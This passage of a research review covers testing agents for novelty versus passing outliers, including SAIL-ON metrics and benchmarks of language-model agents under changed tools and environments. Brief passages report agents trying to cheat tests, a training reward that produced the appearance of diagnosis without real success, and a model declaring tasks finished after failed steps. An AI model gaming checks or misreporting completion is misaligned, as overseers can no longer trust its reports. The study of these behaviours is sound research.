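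The agent in their experiment simulates pushing the cart left and right one step ahead, picks the push with the better result, and never updates its assumptions. The more the experimenters changed the strength of the push, the worse the agent's predictions became. Yet it kept the pole up as well as before across a wide range of push strengths, pole lengths and values of gravity, probably because it only chooses between left and right, and a wrong value for gravity seldom changes which direction is better. A steady sideways force on the cart does change which direction is better, and performance fell as that force grew. No agent could succeed at the extremes, such as when the sideways force was stronger than the push.

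If a new floor raises the corridor's mean crossing time from 60 to 65 seconds, the robot's reference distribution is wrong. But the robot has zero regret if it keeps using the corridor, because the detour takes 70 seconds. Scoring only deliveries will therefore not show whether the robot noticed the change. If the test scores only detection, it will penalise a robot that missed the change, even though the best route stayed the same.

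### How much the dispute matters

The closed-world objection is correct about theories meant to cover every possible novelty. It is weaker against a test, because a test needs only changes that the agent's *designer* did not foresee, and the tester can draw these from a finite list that the designer has not seen. Langley's later remark that open-world learning need not be entirely unconstrained is in effect a similar answer, although it does not mention Boult and colleagues.

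Their own definition is also partly closed, because someone has to choose the dissimilarity function and its threshold, which settles in advance which differences can count. If D compares only crossing times, a floor that makes the robot louder will never count as novel. Boult and colleagues warn testers about deciding beforehand what matters to a task, since a new state of the world may affect it unpredictably. But the warning doesn't give testers a method for choosing, and they now have the difficulty of listing all relevant variables instead of all possible changes.

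Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, raise a more practical problem. If novelty depends on an agent's past, two agents can't face the same novelty unless their experience is identical. A resurfaced corridor might be novel to a robot that has only driven on tiles but not to one that has worked on rubber. Molineaux and colleagues instead define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of who encounters it or when. Their framework distinguishes changes to how the environment behaves, such as a slippery floor, from changes to how it generates situations, such as heavier loads at the start of each trip. They express both in a formal language, which should let a program generate changes at random instead of experts building each one by hand. However, some of these changes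 will count as novel under this definition but be familiar to a particular agent.

The definitions also treat the passer-by differently, and this difference matters more for telling outliers from novelties. Under the minimum rule, the first blocked crossing is a world novelty if no earlier state resembles it, and so is the first crossing of a new floor. The second crossing of that floor is no longer novel because it resembles the first, even though the robot has barely begun to learn about the floor. Boult and colleagues allow the description of the world to include the probabilities of events. A lasting shift in those probabilities then counts as a novelty and one passer-by need not, but a tester has to choose that version deliberately. Under Molineaux and colleagues' definition, a difference between two environments always lasts, and a passer-by whom the original environment could already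 have produced does not create one.

Scheirer, one of Boult's co-authors, still lists whether the environment-based and agent-based views can form a single theory as an open question in *Open Issues in Open World Learning*. Testers can already combine the two views, using transformations to produce changes, regret to find out which changes affect the task, and dissimilarity to check whether a particular agent has met anything like them.

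### The SAIL-ON protocol

The SAIL-ON programme needed a shared list of changes for teams that worked on very different tasks. After several revisions it settled on eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

| Type | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses new openings |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
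| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes the agent's piece |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The boundaries between the eight categories are not sharp. A new corridor floor could be an object with a new attribute or a change to the whole environment. Molineaux and colleagues wrote formal tests for the categories, but they accept that others in the programme may reasonably disagree with them. The order of the list is also no guide to difficulty. In an early version, nine types were tentatively ranked, and from that ranking Langley hypothesised that agents recover more easily from changes to objects than from changes to interactions. Holder and colleagues concluded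 after the programme that nobody has a clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

Pinto, Renz and colleagues describe a test in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*. The agent first trains on ordinary instances of a task, such as levels of a video game. A trial then begins with more ordinary instances. At a point the agent does not know, the tester switches to a changed version of the task and never switches back. The agent attempts each instance once, in order. After each one, the tester records the agent's score and its stated probability that a change has occurred. A conventional agent with no means of dealing with novelty takes the same trial as a baseline. The tester resets the agent after each trial so that it can't carry what it has learned into the next.

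One trial is weak evidence, because an agent may be lucky. In their experiment with the game Angry Birds, Pinto and colleagues used 18 changes with 50 trials each. Every trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 changed ones. Langley had suggested plotting performance over time and marking each change, which should give a scalloped curve that falls at each change and rises as the agent adapts. But if the changes come at random moments, the curves from different trials do not line up, so he proposed measuring the time to detection and the rate of recovery separately.

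### Monopoly with a lime-green Boardwalk

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how the programme applied the protocol to Monopoly. The agent plays a tournament against three fixed opponents. In a tournament of 40 games, for example, the change might begin in game 10 and last to the end. The score is the share of games the agent wins, both over all the changed games and towards the end of the tournament, when it has had time to adapt. The testers have a library of 45 to 50 changes.

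One possible change to Monopoly turns Boardwalk, the most expensive property, from blue to lime green. A player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. Boardwalk is now the only lime-green property, so its owner can build on it at once. If the tester also turns Park Place, the other blue property, lime green, the two still form a set and the game is effectively unchanged. This second version alters more of the board, but an agent that plays as before incurs no regret.

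Some changes are obvious at once, such as a third die on the table, but others are visible only in the statistics. Suppose one die begins to land on six a quarter of the time, with the other five faces equally likely. Every roll is still a number from one to six, so no single roll is surprising, and an outlier detector that examines one roll at a time will never find the change. It takes about 200 rolls, on average, before the evidence favours the biased die over a fair one by 100 to 1.

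The testers also have to keep their changes secret. According to Holder and colleagues, the people who evaluate an agent have often been the people who designed it, in which case nothing in the test is truly unexpected. SAIL-ON therefore put a firewall between its ten design teams and six evaluation teams. Kejriwal and Thomas released an example generator for practice and kept the one used in evaluations private. Secrecy makes the results harder for outside reviewers to check. Even with secrecy, an agent could notice a change in the format of its input rather than in the game, and Kejriwal and Thomas rely on the teams' good faith not to exploit such cues. Scheirer argues that leaks are especially damaging in this field because the range of possible novelties is unbounded and a leak narrows it.

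### Why ordinary accuracy misleads

A common way to test a detector is to shuffle familiar and unfamiliar items together and have it classify each one. Shuffling destroys the order of events, so the tester can't measure how long detection took. It also scatters the effects of a lasting change among ordinary observations. If a tester hides ten crossings of a new floor at random among a thousand crossings of the old one, each slow crossing looks just like one delayed by a pedestrian. A detector can then score well by measuring only how surprising each crossing is.

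Keeping the instances in order does not help if the score ignores the order. Suppose a trial has 15 ordinary instances followed by 100 changed ones, and an agent reports a change at every instance. Its accuracy is 100 out of 115, or 87 percent. Balanced accuracy is meant to correct for unequal numbers by averaging the share of changed instances that the agent reports and the share of ordinary instances that it does not report. This agent's shares are 1 and 0, so it scores 0.5. An agent that never reports a change also scores 0.5, from shares of 0 and 1, although neither agent has detected the change.

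Pinto and colleagues therefore count whole trials. A trial is correctly detected if the agent reports a change at least once after the switch and never before it. Both of the useless agents score zero. In the Angry Birds experiment, one agent correctly detected a certain change in none of the trials, while another correctly detected a different change in 54 percent of trials and raised no false alarms. Both had a balanced accuracy of 0.52. In another case, accuracy and balanced accuracy were both 0.93, although the agent raised a false alarm in 16 percent of trials.

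Detection delay needs a separate measure. The testers count the changed instances that pass before the agent first reports novelty, then average this count over only the correctly detected trials. An agent that detects the easy changes and misses the rest can have a very short average delay, so the average means little without the share of trials detected.

Pinto and colleagues describe their detection measures as independent of the number of ordinary instances. The results do depend on that number, even though the formulas do not contain it, because a longer wait gives an agent more chances to raise a false alarm. In the corridor, CUSUM raises a false alarm about every nine days with a threshold of 5 and every three days with a threshold of 4. In a test with only 20 ordinary crossings, it would raise one in at most about 2 percent of trials with the higher threshold and 6 percent with the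 lower, and a tester might well accept both.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent goes through ten trials. In seven it reports a change only after the switch, in two it raises a false alarm before the switch, and in one it never reports anything. The baseline agent succeeds at 80 percent of its tasks before the switch and 30 percent after it. The agent under test succeeds at 60 percent after the switch.

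| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials | 7 / 10 | 0.70 |
| Trials with a false alarm | 2 / 10 | 0.20 |
| Novelty reaction performance, Holder and colleagues | 60 / 80 | 0.75 |
| Performance task improvement, Holder and colleagues | 60 / (60 + 30) | 0.67 |
| Novelty reaction performance, Pinto and colleagues | 60 / (80 + 60) | 0.43 |

Reaction performance compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it, so 0.75 means the agent performs at three-quarters of the baseline's earlier level. Task improvement compares the two agents after the change, and a score above 0.5 means the agent under test is ahead. The measure in the last row has the same name as the one in the third but uses an earlier formula, published by Pinto and colleagues. An agent that matches the baseline's earlier level scores 1 under the newer formula and 0.5 under the older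 one. The same result could therefore appear as 0.75 in one paper and 0.43 in another, and a reader could wrongly conclude that one agent did much better.

Reaction performance depends heavily on the change itself. If the change makes the task easier, an agent can score well without adapting. In one such Angry Birds case, an agent scored 0.52 on the older formula, slightly above the old standard. It scored 0.49 against the baseline on the changed levels, which means the baseline did slightly better. Where a change made the game much harder, another agent scored only 0.12 against the old standard but 0.74 against the baseline on the same levels.

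Task improvement can also mislead when the baseline fails every task after the change, because an agent that succeeds at only 2 percent of its tasks then gets a perfect 1.0. The two reaction scores are therefore best read together.

Even together, they do not show that the agent adapted. An agent that succeeded at a steady 60 percent of its tasks before and after the switch would get the same 0.75 and 0.67. Testers can partly deal with this by comparing the first tenth of the changed instances with the last tenth, which both sets of metrics allow. A rise suggests learning. A flat line may mean that the agent adapted at once, that the change never affected it, or that it did badly throughout. The tester has to look at the agent's earlier scores to find out which.

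### A protocol without pedestrians

In the protocol as Pinto and colleagues describe it, every instance comes from the ordinary distribution until the switch and from the new one afterward. The protocol doesn't call for isolated outliers. If a tester applied it to the corridor without adding any, the robot would make 10 to 20 normal crossings and then a series of slow ones, so the first very slow crossing would always be the first sign of a new floor.

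Such a test favours the wrong robot. Suppose one robot reports a change at the first crossing over 80 seconds, and another waits for a second such crossing. If the new floor makes every crossing take 85 seconds, both robots detect the change in practically every trial and almost never raise a false alarm. The first robot ranks higher because it has no delay, while the second has a delay of one crossing. But in the real corridor, which has one outlier a day, the first robot would raise about three false alarms every five days. The second would raise about one every nine months, if the outliers occur independently.

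The trial design also encourages haste. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know each trial contains exactly one change. If a designer also learns that the change usually comes after about 15 instances, its chance at each instance is roughly 1 in 15, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the corridor. With one outlier in a hundred and the same spreads as before, the probability of a change after the first slow crossing is then about 87 percent, up from 9 percent for the corridor robot. A rational agent would therefore report a change immediately and usually be right in the test, but a robot with the same habit would usually be wrong in the building.

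The protocol does account for false alarms. Monopoly involves dice and Angry Birds levels vary, so an agent can do badly several times in a row when the environment has not changed, and the false alarm count penalises an agent that mistakes this for novelty. Langley also proposed testing how the level of perceptual noise affects detection. But bad luck with fair dice and ordinary sensor noise are both scatter within the reference distribution. An agent can learn to tolerate that scatter and still have no way of handling a one-off event far outside the distribution.

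In some tests, detecting novelty takes hardly any judgment. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *NovPhy*, built another set of Angry Birds tasks by applying eight novelties to five physical situations, such as rolling and falling. They chose changed tasks in which the old solution fails, to ensure that any agent that succeeded had adapted. As they point out, this makes detection trivial, since the agent only has to notice that its usual shot fails. They suggest separate detection trials in which the old solution still works, but did not include any because their main interest was adaptation. Such trials would stop an agent from detecting a change merely by its failures, but they would still contain no isolated failures for it to disregard.

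### Tests that come closer

Tematelewo's dissertation, which also covers the blocked rain gauges, includes a benchmark called NOVEL-SS, which has a trial in which nothing changes. It uses photographs from automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park. A vision system learns to identify and count ten kinds of animal and to recognise whether they are standing or moving. It then receives 500 ordinary images, 1,500 images of which an unknown share may be novel, and a test set of 1,000. The novelties include unfamiliar species, unfamiliar activities, new combinations of familiar ones, and conditions such as night or fog. During the second stage, the system can request the correct labels for up to half the images, so a false alarm can waste a request.

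One of the nine trials contains no novelty. The benchmark's example system gives each image a novelty score and compares the scores of the latest 40 images with those of the first 300. In the trial without novelty, it raised a false alarm and requested 570 of a possible 750 labels. It requests five labels per batch of ten after an alarm, so the alarm must have come about a quarter of the way through the second stage. The system then retrained itself on the labels. It scored 0.88 for recognising activities, where 1 is perfect, against 0.95 for a system that ignored novelty. It also counted animals less accurately, but recognised species slightly better.

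This is useful evidence that a needless adaptation can do harm, but one trial can't establish how often it happens. The designers had set the detector to raise a false alarm in 10 percent of unchanged trials, so they may have been unlucky. The trial also lacks outliers, such as an ostrich (one of the unfamiliar species) that passes a camera during the first 500 images and then disappears. So a system that asked for labels as soon as it saw an unfamiliar animal wouldn't be penalized for it in that stage.

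Some tests of change detectors mix outliers with lasting changes, such as those on Altamirano and colleagues' simulated series and on the satellite records of Myanmar's forests. These tests stop at whether the detector reports a change, so they don't measure whether an agent that has to act goes back to its old behaviour after a stray event. The cannon task measured this in people, and it is the best model for a test of artificial agents, except that its players knew which kind of event to expect and an agent in the test should not.

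### The missing control

A suitable control would use pairs of trials that are identical up to and including the first surprising observation. In both trials, the robot makes the same ordinary crossings and then one that takes 85 seconds. The corridor then returns to normal in the first trial, while every later crossing is slow in the second. The robot cannot tell the trials apart at the first slow crossing, so the tester learns most from what it does afterwards. Singh and colleagues also test language-model agents on paired tasks, but for a different comparison.

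Three simple robots would score as follows, if the new floor makes every crossing take 85 seconds:

| Robot | Changes detected | Delay | False alarms after a single outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the first slow crossing | 100% | 0 crossings | 100% |
| Waits for a second | 100% | 1 crossing | 0% |
| Never reports a change | 0% | – | 0% |

The first robot looks best if we ignore the last column. When we include it, the second robot's delay of one crossing is clearly worth accepting, unless crossing a bad floor even once is very dangerous. The robot with the blood samples might have good reason to take precautions in both trials, so the tester should record precautions separately from reports of a change and count a precaution as an error only if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

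A false alarm count also misses robots that adapt to an outlier without reporting a change. After the outlier, the tester should check that the robot keeps using the corridor. A robot that switches permanently to the 70-second detour makes about 14 percent fewer trips an hour. The comparison should run long enough to show whether the robot returns to the corridor.

Outliers should be equally frequent in training and test. If they appear only in the test, the agent can't learn how common they are, and the sudden increase in their rate is itself a lasting change. But at a rate of one in a hundred, a phase of 15 ordinary crossings has only a 14 percent chance of containing an outlier, while a phase of 300 has a 95 percent chance. A phase that long is practical for crossing times but slow for games of Monopoly, where a tester may have to use more frequent outliers in both training and test.

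If most trials contain a lasting change, an agent that always reports a change at the first surprise will usually be right. Using equal numbers of outlier and lasting-change trials removes that advantage. The tester needs many of each, because even 50 outlier trials without a false alarm show with 95 percent confidence only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 6 percent.

If every stray event lasted one crossing, designers who learned this could pass the test with a robot that always waits for exactly two slow crossings before adapting. The tester should include stray runs of two, three or more slow crossings, like those behind the cleaning machine, and keep their lengths secret along with the changes. A long enough run is a change worth learning, as with the pallet, so the tester has to set the threshold before the trials begin.

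## Language-model agents in altered software environments

A language-model agent works on a computer by issuing a command or calling another program (a "tool"), reading the result, and choosing what to do next. When a call fails, the agent faces a version of the corridor problem. A server may have been briefly busy, in which case the agent should repeat the call. But if the system now works differently, repeating the call is useless and the agent has to change its plan.

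The agent has one advantage over the delivery robot, because many of its failures come with an error message. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives three examples. If a data service is temporarily unavailable and returns error 503, a retry may work. If an edit fails because the agent left a required field empty, the agent has to correct the call. If a service returns error 403 because the agent lacks a required token, the agent should stop and tell the user. Other messages, such as "file not found", can have several causes, and some changes produce no error.

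When an error message doesn't show whether a fault is temporary, retrying is often a quick way to find out. If a retry takes one step and a proper investigation takes five, retrying first saves steps on average when the chance that the fault has passed is above 20 percent.

That chance is hard to estimate. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified 57,240 discussion threads from the public repositories of tools that agents use. Of the faults they could classify, 91.3 percent were permanent, 8.0 percent came and went, and only 0.75 percent were brief. But few people write a bug report about a timeout that clears on the second try. If users reported half of the permanent faults and one in 10,000 of the brief ones, brief faults would actually be about 40 times as common as permanent ones. The researchers acknowledge this bias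 and treat their figures as a profile for stress tests.

### How AGNI breaks an assumption

A September 2026 study by Singh and colleagues focused on lasting changes. Their agents work in a terminal on tasks such as starting a server or summarising log files, and an automated pipeline called AGNI alters the computer each task runs on.

AGNI first has GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, attempt the original task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, GPT-5.5 reads the records of the attempts and lists the assumptions its strategies relied on, for example that a directory is writable or that a certain command exists. It then proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false, builds the altered environment and writes a new solution that works there. The instructions and the criterion for success stay the same, and the agent gets no warning of the change.

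An altered task has to pass several checks. The new solution must succeed and the old one must fail, which shows that the task is still solvable and that the change matters. GPT-5.5 must also succeed in at least one of eight fresh attempts. Finally, a review of those attempts must find that every success involved adapting to the change and that no attempt tried to cheat the tests.

In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, which agents usually do with a command called nohup. AGNI added a script that intercepts this command and blocks the launch with the message "Operation not permitted". In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, started the server without nohup and finished the task. In another, the same model kept trying launch commands that used nohup, and failed.

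In another task, the agent must count the lines containing ERROR in log files that AGNI has stored in a different text encoding. The usual search runs normally but reports zero. GPT-5.4-mini treated the result as suspect, inspected the raw bytes and got the right counts. A run of the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspect, but it repeated the search and concluded that the files didn't contain ERROR.

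### Results for seven models

Singh and colleagues made 140 pairs of original and altered tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. They ran seven models five times on each task. From the original to the altered tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent on Endless Terminals, from 63.6 to 37.6 percent on TB-Lite and from 56.2 to 39.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0 to 74.5 percent, from 93.2 to 71.7 percent and from 88.8 to 79.7 percent, respectively.

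For the first set, the table also gives the share of altered runs in which the model retried a failed approach, and how often one retry immediately followed another. An attempt that changes a detail but still relies on the broken assumption counts as a retry.

| Model | Success, original | Success, altered | Runs with a retry | Retries followed by another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% | 6% |
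| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 40% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 35% |

Success on the original tasks imperfectly predicts success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but about 12 points worse on the altered ones. It retried in slightly fewer runs than either of them, but after a first retry, it retried again half the time. A failed retry is evidence of a lasting change, and the three models that did best on the altered tasks seldom retried again after one.

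The size of the drop depends partly on which changes AGNI keeps. AGNI discards changes that leave the old solution working, so the drop is larger than a random software update would cause. It also discards changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame, which makes the drop smaller. The assumptions came from GPT-5.5's runs, but the changes were usually relevant to other models too. Across models and test sets, 91 to 99 percent of runs on altered tasks used the part of the system that AGNI had changed.

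### Seeing the change and working out its cause

When Singh and colleagues used the instructions to tell the models what had changed, but not how to deal with it, the models regained an average of 71.7 percent (range 59.2 to 82.1 percent) of the performance they had lost on the first set. They did not regain the rest, which suggests that some altered tasks are harder even for an agent that knows what is different.

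Disclosure helps, but the records of the agents' runs suggest that failing to notice the change is not their only problem. A GPT-5.5-based judge marked how far each run got, in stages that roughly match Langley's monitoring, diagnosis and repair. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was unexpected about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of runs. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 percent of runs, compared with 55.3 percent for Grok-4.20, and found a way round it in 77.5 percent, compared with 47.1 percent.

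Agents sometimes get past an obstacle without understanding it, and they completed fewer tasks when they did. When Grok-4.20 found a way around an obstacle, it completed 64 percent of tasks if it had diagnosed the problem first and 20 percent if it had not. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96 and 68 percent. Diagnosis may not have caused the difference, because easier changes may also be easier to diagnose. Weaker models were also more likely to stop too soon. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished right after a failed or partial step in 31 percent of runs, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.5.

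More reasoning between commands usually helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on altered tasks rose from 41.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 61.9 percent at high effort. Kimi-2.6's success rate was highest at medium effort, at 74.7 percent, and fell to 70.8 percent at high effort.

### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing the task. Training on 8,000 ordinary tasks raised its success rate from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on the original versions of the first test set, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on the altered versions. A method called ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display, reached 68.7 percent on the original versions and 26.3 percent on the altered ones.

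Replacing half of the ordinary tasks with altered ones helped much more than adding further ordinary practice:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Success, original | Success, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half altered, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half altered, from the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, and the model labels the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% |

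In the last row, the model had to mark each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The gains carried over only weakly to the harder TB-Lite tasks, where success on altered versions rose from 2.7 percent with ordinary training to 5.0 percent with training on altered versions of the same tasks. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 24.6 to 35.5 percent on the altered tasks of the first set.

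Rewarding the appearance of diagnosis was less successful. One variant gave extra reward for trying new fixes after a failure and for commands labelled as diagnosis or revision. The share of failures soon followed by such a command rose from 31.5 to 88.2 percent. But the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0 to 41.2 percent, and success on altered tasks fell from 37.9 to 25.1 percent.

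A model that trains on altered tasks half the time may also learn to expect a lasting change whenever something fails. Success on the original tasks stayed about the same or rose, but the experimenters did not add temporary faults to those tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether the agent had become too quick to abandon a command.

### Neither a midway change nor a passing fault

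Every obstacle that AGNI introduces stays until the agent deals with it, so retrying an unchanged command is always the wrong response. There are no matching tasks in which the first failure looks the same but then goes away. As in the tests without stray events, an agent that hastily assumes a lasting change after one failure could therefore score well.

The environment also differs from the agent's expectations from the start and does not change midway, so the study can't measure detection delay or false alarms before a change, both of which the SAIL-ON protocol measures. The agent's expectations come from the model's training, whereas the corridor robot has a log of normal crossings in the same corridor. Singh and colleagues note that they did not test several changes at once or very long tasks. They also used GPT-5.5 to create and check the tasks and judge the runs, which may have introduced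 biases that their checks missed.

### Brief and permanent tool failures

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare brief faults with permanent ones. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, each with a fault-free version and four faulty ones. A fault affects either one call or every call to a tool, and it either produces an error message or silently returns a wrong value, such as a negative number of items in stock. The agent can retry after a brief fault, but after a permanent one it must find another tool or, if none exists, stop and report the problem.

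With a prompt that warned of possible failures, models recovered from 81.4 percent of brief faults with an error message and 38.1 percent of permanent ones. The messages largely identify the type of fault, with wording such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" for brief faults and "Tool Permanently Removed" for permanent ones, so this difference doesn't show that agents have trouble telling the two apart. Permanent faults also require more work after a correct diagnosis.

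The silent faults are closer to the corridor problem. Brief and permanent faults produce the same types of wrong value, so the agent generally has to call the tool again to tell them apart. Recovery fell to about 28 percent for brief faults and 18 percent for permanent ones, mainly because agents trusted the wrong values and so didn't consider whether the fault would last.

Some models don't retry a failed call even when the message invites them to. Woo and colleagues found that, after an error that a retry would have fixed, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases, and one of the five never did. Moving the error into a new message with an instruction to retry, correct the call or stop raised ToolMaze success on faults with error messages by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones. Because the instruction supplies the diagnosis, the gain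 shows that models can use a diagnosis, but not that they can make one themselves.

Other agents retry too much. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested Gemini-3-Flash on two sets of questions. When the model planned one step at a time, it repeated an identical call in 30 to 45 percent of tasks, often after a failure or an empty result. When it planned the whole task in advance, it did so in 1.9 percent of tasks on one set and 5.9 percent on the other. A general instruction to be more persistent would therefore help some models and harm others.

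A retry can also do damage. If a payment request times out, the payment may already have gone through, and repeating the request could charge the customer twice. One safeguard is an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out again. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how agents, including three versions of GPT-5.6, handle such timeouts. It scores each decision against every hidden state that fits what the agent has observed, so a reckless retry gets no credit just because it turned out well.

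In one experiment, two versions, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key in all 40 decisions. The third, Luna, did so in 39 of 40 when the prompt labeled an extra, unneeded key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". The experiment covers just four tasks, but it shows that a newer model's response to a failure can still depend on a label. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a more cautious design, in which a program checks whether the action took effect and retries only if it did not.

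### Tools that change after the agent has learned them

Sometimes an agent can learn of a change by reading the tool's current description. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tests agents with altered tool descriptions, argument formats and lists of available tools. It adds a program that checks each call against the current format and gives the model one chance to repair it. On one test, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 58.0 to 80.5 percent, and the program corrected 33 of the 45 failures the changes had caused. Retrying alone did not explain the improvement.

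Such a check can't catch a change that leaves the format intact. *Experience Rot* (2026) includes cases in which a number keeps its range but changes its meaning, so an old call still looks valid. In the experiment, agents receive a record of their own past work, and the environment then changes. The experiment measures whether they check the environment before reusing that experience. Agents used documentation of a change when it came with the task, but much less when it was in the tool's description.

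*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) includes the mid-session change that AGNI lacks. Several tools can do the same job, and the group that is reliable changes without notice. A parallel session without the change serves as a control. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Less capable models often left out the reliable tools, and the strongest kept using them alongside the others.

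*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes both temporary faults and changes partway through. An agent has 28 tools with meaningless names and must discover by trial what each one does, then use them in five successive tasks. In one condition, 15 percent of valid calls return a timeout. In another, seven tools swap names between tasks. A third sets time limits on some tasks, and a final condition combines all three.

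Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 of its five-task episodes with timeouts alone and all 20 with changed names alone, but none in the combined condition. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 17, 18 and 5 in the same three conditions. The drop in the combined condition can't be attributed entirely to agents confusing passing faults with real changes, because time limits also contribute. On their own, they reduced Sonnet 5's completed episodes to 14. An agent that reads carefully can also tell the two problems apart, since a timeout produces a timeout message, while a renamed tool returns an unfamiliar result or an error about its arguments.

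The models' habits shifted in opposite directions in the combined condition. Sonnet 5 became more persistent, immediately repeating 83.5 percent of timed-out calls, up from 71.8 percent with timeouts alone, and its calls to outdated names rose from 2.3 to 5.3 per task. GPT-5.4 immediately repeated only 34.0 percent of timed-out calls, down from 47.3 percent, and made slightly fewer calls to outdated names, partly because it often quit early. Toh and colleagues report that most models retried less when changes were also possible. By their measure of eventual retries, this holds for only eight of the 15 models, and the exceptions include Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

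The agents also recovered inefficiently from the changed names. The seven names move round in a ring, so an agent that remembers the old assignments can find a moved tool by following the chain. If the old name of the file-listing tool now runs a network test, the agent can next try the network test's old name, and so on until it finds the file-listing tool. This takes six extra calls for a moved tool, or about 4.25 per task on average, because some tasks need no moved tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 19 more actions per task than it did with unchanged names, and Sonnet 5 used about 21 more. Neither had finished learning the original names, so comparing them with the 4.25 figure is somewhat unfair, but they followed the chain little more often than they would have by choosing names at random.
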